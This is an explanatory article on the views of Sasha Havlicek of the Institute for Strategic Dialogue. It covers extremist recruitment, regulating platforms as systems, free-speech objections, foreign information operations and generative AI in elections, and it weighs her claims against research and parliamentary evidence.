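# Sasha Havlicek's public views on online harms, platform regulation and AI

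## Who Sasha Havlicek is and where she has set out her views

Sasha Havlicek is chief executive of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank that studies and runs programmes against extremism and online manipulation. She co-founded it in 2006 with the publisher George Weidenfeld. Since then she has advised governments, joined the boards of several international initiatives and spoken publicly about online harms. These are injuries to people or public life that online services carry or worsen, such as abuse, recruitment to violence and organised deception. Her early work at ISD dealt mainly with terrorist recruitment, while her later work has dealt more with disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive), platform regulation and the conduct of foreign states.

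Havlicek came to the field from conflict resolution. According to the Belgrade Security Forum's *Sasha Havliček*, an undated speaker's biography, she was a senior director at the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, where she ran the conflict resolution programmes. She also sat on a task force of the Stability Pact, an international programme for the Balkans after the wars of the 1990s. ISD grew out of the Club of Three, a network for high-level European discussion that Weidenfeld founded in 1996. ISD first focused on social cohesion and radicalisation, at a time when far-right and Islamist extremism were rising in Europe. It now has about 120 staff and branches in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Jordan and the United States.

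The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's staff profile, *Sasha Havlicek*, lists her outside posts. She sits on the advisory board of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. The forum shares digital fingerprints of terrorist material so that each company can spot copies. She also advises the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments against terrorist content online. New Zealand and France launched it with technology companies in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch. She is a founding board member of the Forum on Information and Democracy, which Reporters Without Borders and other civil-society groups created in 2019 to recommend ways to govern the online information space. She also advises an international partnership against technology-facilitated gender-based violence, a subject she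 spoke about in 2026.

### Programmes with the technology companies, and ISD's money

ISD's early response to extremist propaganda was to put out rival messages, known in the field as counter-narratives, with help from technology companies. In 2011 Google Ideas, Google's policy unit (later Jigsaw), launched the Against Violent Extremism network at a summit in Dublin. Its members are former extremists and survivors of extremist violence who work together to counter extremists' stories. ISD manages the network. Powerbase's *Institute for Strategic Dialogue*, a profile on a wiki about lobbying and influence, describes Google Ideas and the Gen Next Foundation as partners in it.

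Other schemes with technology companies were also voluntary and worked by adding speech, without placing a legal duty on any company to change how its service ran. The Belgrade Security Forum biography credits Havlicek with an "Innovation Hub", in which Facebook, Google and Twitter provided technical and marketing skills to people working against extremism on the front line, and with the Online Civil Courage Initiative. She launched the initiative in Germany with Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, to support people who answer hate speech and extremism on social media. Facebook later started a British version. In 2017 Microsoft announced a partnership with ISD to discourage radicalisation to violence.

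Over the same years, she chaired the Policy Planners' Network on Countering Radicalisation, in which officials from 11 countries compared their policies. She also co-chaired an EU working group on online radicalisation from 2012 to 2015.

ISD's funding comes from governments, technology companies and private philanthropy. Its foundation donors have included the Gates Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Gen Next Foundation and the Open Society Foundations. It has partnered with public bodies in Canada, Norway, Germany, Britain, New Zealand, Australia and the United States, and with the European Commission. The German foreign ministry pays for its Digital Policy Lab, a working group in which governments discuss how to regulate disinformation, hate speech and extremism online. Microsoft and Meta have taken part in funded projects. Google's charitable arm supported two funds that ISD ran for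 British organisations, one of £1 million from 2017 and one of £800,000 with the Mayor of London. ISD has also done funded work with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and Havlicek sits on its advisory board.

ISD takes money from governments and from the companies those governments regulate, so it is open to suspicion of favouring either. A government may like research that justifies more control over speech, and a company may prefer a counter-speech campaign, which costs it little, to a law. This does not show that any given ISD finding is wrong, and the company money did not stop ISD from later giving the UK Parliament evidence on harmful algorithms. Still, a reader should want to know who paid for a particular study.

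InfluenceWatch, a website on which the conservative Capital Research Center profiles advocacy groups, puts "disinformation" and "extremism" in quotation marks when it lists ISD's areas of work. It calls what ISD monitored during elections in Germany, Sweden, the United States and elsewhere between 2017 and 2020 "alleged disinformation". This different kind of scepticism seems to be about the labels themselves and who gets to apply them, which is close to the free-speech objection to regulating platforms.

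### The testimony of July 2015

According to ISD's profile, which doesn't name any hearings, Havlicek has testified before the US Congress and the UK Parliament. *Women Under ISIS Rule* (2015), the official transcript of a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 29 July 2015, lists her as the first of four witnesses. Most of the hearing concerned women whom the Islamic State group (ISIS) had captured, enslaved or forced into marriage in Iraq and Syria, but Havlicek spoke about women who had chosen to go there from Western countries.

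Citing official estimates from the start of that year, she put the number of Western women who had travelled to join ISIS at well over 550 and said it would have grown substantially since. ISD had spent a year following the social media accounts of women who had made the journey. She objected to the press calling them foreign fighters, because ISIS did not let them fight, but she thought they were as much agents of the group as the men were. They recruited other women online, taunted men who had stayed at home, and urged those who could not travel to do damage where they were. Some served in the Al-Khansa brigade, an all-female morality police. In testimony reproduced in the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Women Under ISIS Rule Examined by House Committee*, she called the women "brutal, sometimes violent, enforcers" of the group's penal code.

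Her view differed from that of the chairman, Ed Royce, who had opened the session by speaking of girls whom ISIS had "brainwashed". A study of social media accounts will find women who post a great deal in praise of ISIS, but it will tend to miss those who went quiet, or who regretted the journey and could not say so. The evidence therefore supports her point that some Western women were willing propagandists better than it supports any estimate of what share of them were.

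Havlicek argued that Western governments had focused too much on poverty and inequality in explaining why the women went. The women in ISD's data did not fit any one social or economic type, and she believed the same was true of male recruits. Their grievances were mostly about identity and the oppression of Muslims around the world. They also described Western emancipation as a trick for turning women into sexual objects, and as an example she cited an online image that parodied a cosmetics advertisement by using a fully veiled woman as the model. But she gave more weight to the appeal of the ideology, which she said its promoters had been spreading for three decades, and of what she called "Brand Caliphate", the promise of a share in building a pure Islamic state. BuzzFeed News' *Congress Eyes Social Media As ISIS Recruits Western Women* quoted her description of what this offered a young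 recruit: "adventure, belonging and sisterhood, romance, spiritual fulfillment".

Havlicek told the committee that drones and border checks would not stop radicalisation, and that governments needed "a proportional soft power strategy" to "drown out ISIS both on and offline". She said the group's propaganda, which used memes, purpose-built apps and a decentralised network of supporters, had gone more or less unanswered. She wanted professional counter-narratives, especially from former extremists and survivors, with more women delivering them, and tools to help teachers and social workers spot the first signs of grooming.

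Havlicek's confidence in that programme and her lack of demands on the platforms both matter for her later views. She told the committee that ISD had data from its own experiments to prove that counter-narratives could reach and affect people at risk. She gave no figures in her oral statement, and it is much easier to show that a message reached someone than that it changed their behaviour. In the same statement, she described social media as a place where ISIS was winning, and the failure she identified was that nobody had organised a competent reply. She did not mention the software that ranks posts or propose any legal duty for the companies.

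### The evidence at Westminster

The ISD profile gives no committee or date for the British half of the claim, and neither do the other biographies that repeat it, including those from the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation and think tank, and WEXFO, a Norwegian forum on freedom of expression. The older Belgrade biography mentions only Congress.

It remains unclear which committee Havlicek herself addressed, and when. ISD contributed to two inquiries by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. It sent written evidence for *Radicalisation* (2016), but Havlicek is not on the list of people who appeared in person over seven sessions between October 2015 and February 2016. ISD's witness for a later inquiry, on new forms of extremism, was Milo Comerford, its director of policy and research on counter-extremism. UK Parliament dates that session to 28 October 2025. His evidence can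 be attributed to him and ISD, but not to Havlicek personally.

The 2016 report also shows how British politicians were talking about the companies a year after Havlicek's appearance in Washington. The committee wrote that social media firms were "consciously failing" to combat the use of their sites to promote terrorism. It wanted the government to make them publish quarterly figures on the sites and accounts they had taken down, with reasons. Much like Havlicek, it also asked for more counter-narratives and for training that drew on former extremists. Her oral statement to Congress had dealt only with counter-speech, while the MPs were already calling for compulsion as well.

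### From extremist recruiters to platforms and states

Havlicek's short biographies show which subjects she and ISD have put forward at different times, though they are a crude record of her thinking because press officers often write such texts and hosts trim them. The Belgrade biography is undated but must be later than mid-2015, because it mentions her invitation to testify in Congress. It describes her field as counter-extremism and foreign policy. Metaverse Safety Week's *Sasha Havlicek*, also undated, adds digital information operations and electoral interference to her expertise. It also lists major programmes with Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and advisory work for the UK's counter-extremism commission and the Mayor of London. The WEXFO biography describes her expertise as extremist movements and "digital policy".

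The profile on ISD's own site says she counters "weaponised hate, disinformation and extremism, on- and offline", and Aspen Digital's *Sasha Havlicek*, on a site about AI and elections, uses the same phrase. The OECD's 2026 biography, *Sasha Havlicek*, drops the word "disinformation" and instead lists "weaponised hate, extremism in all its ideological forms, and authoritarian state information operations". It also omits the Forum on Information and Democracy but keeps her other advisory boards. ISD's profile still carries the earlier wording, under a site-wide banner that refers to "terrorism, extremism and authoritarianism" in all their ideological forms.

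ISD's structure moved in the same direction when its American arm merged on 1 January 2026 with the Alliance for Securing Democracy, until then a project at the German Marshall Fund. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *ISD-US and the Alliance for Securing Democracy announce merger* (2025), the two organisations said they shared a commitment to countering digital authoritarianism, foreign interference and hybrid threats. Much of this work concerns what European officials call foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), meaning deceptive or coercive conduct by a foreign state or its proxies to influence another country's public debate.

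Havlicek's organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), has also examined the platforms' own software. In January 2025 it submitted *ISD Written Evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Inquiry* (2025) to a House of Commons inquiry into social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms. The submission took the British riots of summer 2024 as its case study. It covered the algorithms companies use to moderate content and recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees and their order. It also covered the making of content with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. The submission shows what ISD was working on, but it is not a statement of Havlicek's own.

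During the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2026, Havlicek took part in a ministerial roundtable on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls, held by Croatia and UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality. On 25 September the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published a notice, *ISD CEO Sasha Havlicek participates in UN Women roundtable on technology-facilitated violence*, which summarised UN Women's article on the event. According to the notice, she stressed the wider online ecosystem of misogyny and the part that algorithms can play in amplifying harmful content aimed at young men.

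Eleven years before her UN remarks, Havlicek told Congress that propagandists and other young women online had persuaded young women to admire ISIS. At the UN, she attributed some of the persuasion online to platforms' algorithms. The one-line paraphrase of those remarks does not show how large a part she thinks algorithms play, or whether she thinks they turn young men towards misogyny or mainly feed those already looking for it.

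## Her case for regulating platforms as systems, and the free-speech objection

By 2023 Havlicek thought that counter-messages, the remedy she had recommended to Congress in 2015, were not enough. In *We need transparency, not censorship, to address hate speech and other harms*, Havlicek (2023) recalled that ISD had spent years working with civic groups on speech that would outcompete hate. She and her colleagues came to see that the platforms' recommender systems boosted some kinds of content and sometimes sent abusive material to people who were not looking for it. This extra reach, usually called algorithmic amplification, matters to her argument because counter-messages have to compete for the same reach on terms that the platform sets.

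### What she thinks the platforms do

Havlicek's explanation is that platforms earn money by holding people's attention, so their software favours whatever keeps them watching or arguing. She made this point on BBC Radio 4 in 2022, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Algorithms and pandemic pressure* (2022). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, she said that the business model "disproportionately amplifies the most sensationalist, the most extreme rather than the moderate", according to the institute's *WEF highlights panel on platform accountability featuring ISD CEO Sasha Havlicek* (2025). She calls the result a "curated speech environment", as opposed to a free one, because companies decide who sees what and do so for profit.

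The 2023 article gives examples from ISD's research in which platforms served teenage boys material that encouraged hatred and violence towards women, suggested hashtags that abused female politicians, and recommended white nationalist literature. Havlicek added that the most vulnerable users often receive the most harmful content, but gave no figures. She returned to boys and misogyny at the UN Women roundtable in September 2026. The Croatian prime minister, Andrej Plenković, opened that meeting by saying that online violence "is not simply a digital problem", ISD reported. This seems compatible with Havlicek's reported emphasis on a wider ecosystem of misogyny.

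Why not just remove the worst posts? Part of her answer is volume. ISD found that antisemitic hate speech on Twitter more than doubled after Elon Musk took over the company in 2022, even though Twitter was removing a great deal of it. Removal wasn't keeping pace with posting. (The doubling doesn't by itself convict the recommender system, since it would also follow if more people posted such things or if banned users came back.)

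Much of what worries her is also lawful. When a BBC reporter interviewing Musk offered "slightly racist or slightly sexist" posts as examples of hate speech, Havlicek disagreed. ISD reserves the term for activity that seeks to dehumanise, demonise, exclude, harass, threaten or incite violence against people because of who they are, and she accepted that Americans have a right to express abhorrent views. Her position implies that taking posts down can't be the whole remedy.

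She is not much more hopeful about companies policing themselves. She wrote that few of them want to host terrorists and that they have rules against it, but that they enforce the rules inconsistently and in secret. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that she named this failure at a panel in February 2024 as one of four causes of a worsening threat. The others were algorithmic amplification, the blending of different kinds of threat, and the platforms' gradual closing of researchers' access to data. She also told the panel that spikes in online hate "track very clearly" with spikes in violence and polarisation offline. This is a correlation, and a war or a terrorist attack could cause both.

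### What she asks for

In the same talk, Havlicek called transparency the "sine qua non" and "the single biggest thing we could ask for this year". In her article, she had broken it down into independent audits of which kinds of speech get an unfair advantage, data access for researchers and regulators, independent review of what companies take down and why, and a fair appeals process for users.

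Havlicek wants platforms to disclose more than their code, and Twitter's 2023 release of source code for its "For You" page shows why. She objected that the release lacked the context needed to explain why people saw particular tweets, and that the service was changing so fast that the code might be out of date within days. Code can show which signals a ranking program uses, but researchers need data from the running service to find out which posts it promotes and to whom. Twitter had just made that data extremely expensive.

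She made a slightly different case to American readers in an article for *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper. She asked for strong federal privacy laws and consumer protection legislation alongside transparency rules, according to the summary in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Engage or enrage* (2023).

She came closest to discussing risk assessment at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's (ISD) *Sasha Havlicek speaks at VivaTech conference*, she told businesses and investors that anyone developing a product "should be responsible for thinking through the risks to society", as in almost every other sector. She urged them to invest in "safety by design", which means dealing with foreseeable dangers before releasing a product. In the remarks ISD published, she did not say who would check a company's assessment, or what should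 happen if a company found a serious risk and did nothing. In the 2024 talk, she expected disclosure to help with this by informing legislators and motivating platforms to improve. This may be optimistic, because a company can publish an embarrassing audit without changing its feed.

### One video under two kinds of rule

Suppose a 14-year-old boy who watches fitness clips is recommended a video in which a man says that women are deceitful by nature and that a boy who trusts one is a fool. The video threatens nobody and breaks no law. He watches to the end, which the recommender system counts as interest, and the next day it shows him three more like it. Within a couple of weeks, such videos make up much of what he sees.

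Under a content rule, somebody reports the video and the company decides whether it breaks the law or the platform's terms. The video breaks neither, so it stays up. Nobody has to consider the other videos, or the fact that the boy never searched for any of them. To cover this case with a content rule, a legislature would have to ban the opinion the video expresses.

Systemic regulation makes a company assess and reduce the risks of its service as a whole, instead of ruling on individual posts. Here the company would have to measure how often its system sends such videos to boys of that age, and how quickly it sends more after one of them watches to the end. It might then test giving less weight to watch time on children's accounts, or breaking up long runs of similar videos, and record what changed. The original video would remain available to anyone who looked for it.

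But the company cannot count "such videos" without deciding which ones belong in the category. Regulating platforms as systems therefore still requires judgements about lawful speech, applied to whole classes of content at once. Much of the free-speech dispute is about who makes those judgements.

### The duties in EU and British law

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, comes closest to what Havlicek wants. Its heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies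 must examine how their recommender systems influence these risks. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, with particular attention to fundamental rights. These measures can include testing and adapting recommender systems.

The boy's feed could come under these articles even though every video in it is lawful. Other parts of the Act cover most of Havlicek's list by providing for yearly independent audits, data access for approved researchers, and user complaints. In April 2023, before the main duties took effect, she called the law "a glimmer of light" and added the condition "if properly enforced".

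Politicians do not always separate the two kinds of rule. At Davos, the French technology minister, Clara Chappaz, defended the Act by saying that what is illegal offline should be illegal online, which is a principle about content. She added that platforms must also reduce the systemic risks of disinformation, but can choose how. Both statements describe the Act accurately, and both appear in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Truth vs Myth in Elections* (2025).

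Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, is narrower. Companies must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, content harmful to children. They must consider their algorithms in both assessments and then act on the risks. They have no general duty to assess effects on civic discourse or public security. Content harmful to children includes material that is abusive about people because of their sex or incites hatred against them. The crudest videos in the boy's feed would probably count, though one that presents contempt for women as dating advice might not. The duties to protect children would not cover him if he were 19.

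The Online Safety Act Network, a group of civil society organisations and academics, raised this weakness with the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. The committee's *Combatting new forms of extremism* (2026) reports the network's view that the Act has a "binary model of illegal content versus problem-free content". That model fits badly with material that nudges people towards a harmful ideology in small steps. The MPs concluded that the Act has gaps, particularly for harmful content below the criminal threshold, and that smaller, high-risk platforms were not getting enough scrutiny.

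Other witnesses blamed the regulator more than the law. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, praised the Act when he testified in October 2025, but complained that Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into 69 websites and none into a major platform. In March 2026 Ofcom sent Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube a list of demands, including safer children's feeds. That demand would involve examining information about the platforms' algorithms and what they promote to children.

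### How strong is the causal claim?

Milo Comerford, giving ISD's evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, argued that platforms are happy to discuss how much terrorist material they have taken down but would rather not discuss the systems that serve it to young people (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said, for example, that someone can open an account on X as a minor, engage with pro-Hitler posts, and quickly find that the first ten posts on the "For You" page are pro-Hitler, even if they follow none of the accounts behind them.

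Comerford did not say how many accounts ISD had tried or how much engagement it took. If the result is typical, the system heavily promotes more of whatever a user has already shown interest in, which is a serious failing on a child's account. But the result does not show that the system would recommend Hitler content to a boy who had clicked on football. Another witness, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, asked how anyone could judge a platform's systems without monitoring how much bad content was on it. Comerford replied that "meaningful data access" was also missing.

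Comerford also cited research from University College London in which misogyny predicted violent extremist intentions, willingness to use violence against other people and support for violence against women. This helps explain why Havlicek treats misogyny as part of the extremism problem. However, the finding does not show that misogyny causes these attitudes, or where the men picked up their views.

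In *Radicalism*, a written answer of 1 December 2025, the British security minister, Jarvis (2025), said that the Home Office looked closely at the effect of social media algorithms on extremism but that it was "difficult to prove empirically or universally". Four months later the Home Affairs Committee went further, concluding that profit-maximising algorithms were helping to spread extremist content, and that this was contributing to young people's growing involvement in extremism. But it also said that the UK lacks the evidence base to keep pace with new forms of extremism, and recommended a long-term research programme to build one. The committee relied mainly on witnesses. One of them, Joe Whittaker of Swansea University, said that the larger platforms were getting better at pushing extremist content down the feed, but that their algorithms continued to promote legal but harmful material.

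Randomised experiments can test part of the chain. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to spot posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more cooled by a similar amount. So the order of a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, at least slightly and in the short run.

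An earlier, much larger experiment points the other way. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. They gave some of these users feeds in chronological order for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Their polarisation did not change significantly. Switching off a recommender system seems to be a blunt remedy, and which content a platform ranks up or down may matter more than whether it ranks content at all.

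Neither experiment involved teenage boys, misogyny or recruitment to violence. There may never be an experiment on recruitment to violence, because violence is too rare to show up among a few thousand volunteers and no ethics board would let researchers expose boys to hateful content to test its effects. Havlicek's claim that engagement ranking can favour hostile content has reasonable support. The further claim that it turns people into extremists rests on case histories, test accounts and inference. That evidence needn't be conclusive to justify a duty to assess risk, but it would have to be much stronger to justify a duty to suppress lawful speech.

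### The censorship charge

Republicans in the US Congress made the opposing case in 2025. The House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, in July and held a hearing, *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation*, in September. The committee's majority argued that terms such as "hate speech" and "disinformation" are broad enough to cover ordinary political opinion. The report cited a European Commission workshop whose materials treated the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The majority also argued that fines under the Digital Services Act, which can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, give platforms a strong reason to suppress too much speech, and that because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, European standards end up governing what Americans may say to one another.

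Research groups face a related accusation. In hearings that spring, Republicans and their witnesses spoke of a "censorship-industrial complex", in which governments fund outside organisations whose findings put pressure on platforms to suppress lawful speech. On this theory, the government does indirectly what the First Amendment forbids it to do. ISD takes government money and studies lawful as well as unlawful speech, so it is the kind of organisation the theory describes.

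Havlicek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2023, when commentators accused ISD of belonging to a partisan conspiracy after the BBC put ISD's Twitter research to Musk. She replied that exposing and reporting hateful activity is not censorship, and that ISD monitors left-wing as well as right-wing and Islamist extremism. She also tried to use the complaint to argue for audits, saying that left and right both believe platforms are biased against them and that neither can find out without an audit, which would reveal what companies "de-boost" as well as what they boost. At Davos she said it was slightly disingenuous to frame the dispute as a "binary free speech debate". But according to Digital Watch's transcript, she conceded that people in her field had perhaps not defined clearly enough what they were looking for, which includes networks of fake accounts as well as falsehoods.

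This defends research and disclosure well, but it is a weaker defence of Article 35, under which a regulator can penalise a company for doing too little about risks that lawful speech creates. A company's curation of a feed also does not necessarily put the feed outside the protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display, and how, as expression protected by the First Amendment, much like a newspaper editor's choices. The court left open whether this holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which are the feeds Havlicek complains about most.

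David Kaye, an American law professor who testified at the September hearing, offers a way to tell the acceptable duties from the dangerous ones. He was the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020, and in a 2018 report to the UN Human Rights Council he applied the test in international human rights law to online content. Under that test, a state may restrict expression only through a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and by necessary and proportionate means. He warned governments against vague rules and heavy penalties that leave companies to judge what is lawful, and urged them to require transparency and access to a remedy instead.

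Havlicek's requests for audits, data and appeals easily pass that test. A duty to reduce undefined "harmful" content would probably fail it. The case of the boy's feed falls somewhere between the two. Deleting the video would silence the speaker for every audience, but if the platform only stops promoting it to 14-year-olds, he can still publish and others can still find him. However, a speaker whose audience shrinks this way may never learn why. The Digital Services Act addresses this by requiring platforms to give users reasons for demoting posts as well as for removing them, and the appeal Havlicek wants would also have to cover demotion.

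## Her warnings about foreign interference and generative AI, and the evidence on their effects

Some of what Havlicek wants platforms to expose is the work of foreign governments. She discussed this most fully on a panel about elections at Davos on 22 January 2025. When the moderator, John Harris of Politico, suggested that manipulation had not defined the 2024 elections as many had feared, Havlicek disagreed. She said that the Kremlin, the Chinese Communist Party and Iran had all stepped up their information and cyber operations, and that these had been "very effective in many parts of the West", according to Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript.

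### What she says hostile states do

According to Havlicek, these states combine several methods. They hack into public and private infrastructure, often alongside hacktivists (hackers with a political cause). They run botnets, here meaning networks of automated or fake accounts that make an opinion look more popular than it is. They also use influencers who already reach audiences that governments and newspapers don't. None of this costs much by military standards, and she said that "little bits of money go a long way in asymmetric warfare."

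She wants to distinguish such methods from plain falsehood. Botnets can spread true stories, and people who post false ones may believe them. In *Protection vs. censorship*, a World Economic Forum article on the Davos discussions, Serrano (2025) reports Havlicek's warning that fake accounts distort debate in ways the average user cannot see. British and EU officials make a similar distinction with the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), which describes conduct, whether or not the claims involved are true. The distinction helps her answer the free-speech objection, because a platform can remove fake accounts without anyone judging what they posted.

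On how these campaigns use divisions at home, she said only that platforms are sorting people into "completely distinct ecosystems of information". Nina Jankowicz, who runs the American Sunlight Project, a US group that researches disinformation, was more specific when she gave evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2025. The most successful campaigns, she said, work on "pre-existing fissures" in a society and need few outright lies. In 2024 her group found 1,100 accounts, probably automated, that repeatedly reposted Russian propaganda within 60 seconds of its appearance. More than 800 were still active a year later. They had posted 11.1 million times in twelve months, on subjects that included the war in Gaza and the cost of housing in Britain and America. (That is a measure of output. It doesn't say how many people read any of it.)

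Havlicek's main answer is transparency, as it is for platforms generally. "Where authoritarian regimes respond with censorship, we must respond through sharp transparency," she said, meaning above all that independent researchers should get data. She also credited the protections that many countries had set up before 2024 with containing the disruption, and said they were still necessary. The United States has since dismantled much of its own protection. Jankowicz told the MPs that the US government had dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's unit against foreign propaganda, and had closed or drastically cut the FBI's and the intelligence agencies' teams on foreign influence.

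Her other proposal was that democracies should "take a leaf out of the bad actor book" and build up "proxy influencers". This is close to the counter-narratives she recommended to Congress in 2015, with more attention to who delivers them. It is also hard to reconcile with her call for transparency. Influencers who speak for a government without saying so are doing what she objects to in hostile states, but if they disclose it they may lose the audience that made them useful. She did not address this at Davos. Moldova's prime minister, Dorin Recean, who was on the same panel, said that his government had turned to influencers in the last two weeks of its campaign and that even they had trouble reaching people outside their own bubbles.

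### Moldova, Romania and a fake celebrity clip

Havlicek cited Moldova and Romania as places where foreign operations had had "enormous impacts" on electoral debate. Recean said that Russia had spent the equivalent of 2.5% of Moldova's GDP over three years and had tried to buy the votes of about 300,000 people with cash. He also described a propaganda film in which schoolchildren in uniform trained with Kalashnikovs in front of an EU flag. Serrano's article calls the film an AI-generated deepfake (realistic audio, images or video of a person made or altered with AI). In the transcript, Recean does not say that the film was made with AI, though he says elsewhere that AI makes disinformation easier.

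Moldovans approved the goal of EU membership in October 2024 by less than one percentage point. Almost anything could have affected a result that close, but nobody can separate the effect of the film from the effect of the cash. The evidence from Romania is no clearer. Its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, after the intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had won the first round. The Romanian news site Snoop then reported that a mainstream party, the National Liberals, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting him. How much of the online promotion came from Moscow remains in dispute.

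In 2025, ISD analysts studied Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, a Russia-aligned campaign that publishes fake videos under the names of real news outlets, universities and police forces. It impersonated more than 80 organisations in the first three months of that year. Some videos combined real footage of an expert with an AI-generated imitation of their voice. Most of the posts got little attention from real people. The exception was a fake E! News clip claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. It drew millions of views, and Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. both shared it.

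ISD has also documented a Russian operation that hijacked accounts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. A hijacked account comes with a name, a history and followers, so the operator doesn't have to build an audience from scratch. Both operations suggest that the scarce resource is someone people already listen to, which is also Havlicek's point about influencers.

### The parliamentary inquiry

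The Foreign Affairs Committee's report *Disinformation diplomacy*, published on 27 March 2026, called foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) an "existential threat" to democratic societies. It identified Russia as the leading state behind FIMI, followed by China and Iran, the same three states Havlicek named. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told the committee that Russia planned to spend €30 million a week on state propaganda. But the Foreign Office's written evidence described much of Russia's output as "poor quality", with limited authentic interaction online, so the large budget is evidence of intent but seems a poor guide to results.

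One of the committee's examples shows how a minor story can spread. In 2023 many people in France believed that bedbugs were spreading through the country, and some posts falsely blamed Ukrainian refugees. A French minister later said that Russian-linked accounts had amplified the story to weaken support for Ukraine. By then, British media, including the BBC, had reported on the infestation. The report does not estimate how far the story would have spread without the Russian-linked accounts.

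The MPs asked for a National Counter Disinformation Centre and more money for the Foreign Office's work on hybrid threats. They also wanted the government to amend the Online Safety Act so that companies must be open about their algorithms, which is close to what Havlicek has demanded. They called for an urgent review of the criminal offence of foreign interference, because it is so hard to prove that someone posted on behalf of a foreign power. Researchers face the same difficulty, and will struggle to measure the effects of foreign posts if they cannot reliably identify them.

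### What she has said about generative AI

Havlicek's statements about generative AI are fewer and shorter. At Davos in January 2025 she accepted part of Harris's premise, that the feared "one major bit of AI that would disrupt the election" had not arrived. She did see "plummeting trust because of the existence of AI" and a lot of low-level disruption, including bomb threats and the intimidation of election workers. ISD's *Sasha Havlicek discusses 'Truth vs Myth in Elections' at WEF's annual meeting* summarises her remarks in the same way.

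On 30 March, probably in 2026, Havlicek spoke at the University of Chicago's Institute of Politics. According to ISD, she discussed how AI tools had boosted Chinese, Russian and Iranian capabilities in information and cyber operations. ISD's summary gives no figures. Jankowicz's evidence suggests one way this could work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let an operator with poor English write a post in flawless, idiomatic English, produce an image to go with it and ask when to publish. Jankowicz expected this to help China in particular, whose earlier networks had been easy to spot.

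Deepfakes are a small part of what Havlicek has said in public. Her undated article on information literacy, which the World Economic Forum summarises in Japanese, lists them alongside viral falsehoods and emotionally manipulative posts as things that make the information environment harder to interpret. In Chicago she also raised the psychological effect on minors of chatbots that present themselves as human, and called for guardrails. This is a child-safety concern, and its validity does not depend on claims about elections.

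Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, lists Havlicek as the founder of ISD on the website of its AI Elections project. Her biography there mentions no specific contribution to the project. Its three risk checklists, on local voter suppression, influence operations in other languages, and deepfaked public figures, are Aspen Digital's work rather than hers.

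Two of those risks combined in January 2024, when thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. An American political consultant was behind the call, so the case supports concern about deepfakes more than concern about foreign states.

### The case that people overestimated AI

In *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators overstated AI's influence on the 2024 elections. Their reasons mainly concern voters. AI makes false content easier to produce, but such content was already plentiful, and its effect is limited because most people give politics little attention. Those who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits views they already hold.

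Better quality may not change much either. A deepfake can look more convincing than a crude forgery, but an old photograph with a false caption can also deceive people, and it is free. AI can write a different message for each voter, but the sender still needs accurate data about those voters and a way to reach them. Tailoring may also add little persuasive power. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were on average no more persuasive than its generic ones.

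Counts from 2024 fit this view. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and judged that half involved no intent to deceive. They thought people could have made equally misleading versions of many of the others cheaply without AI.

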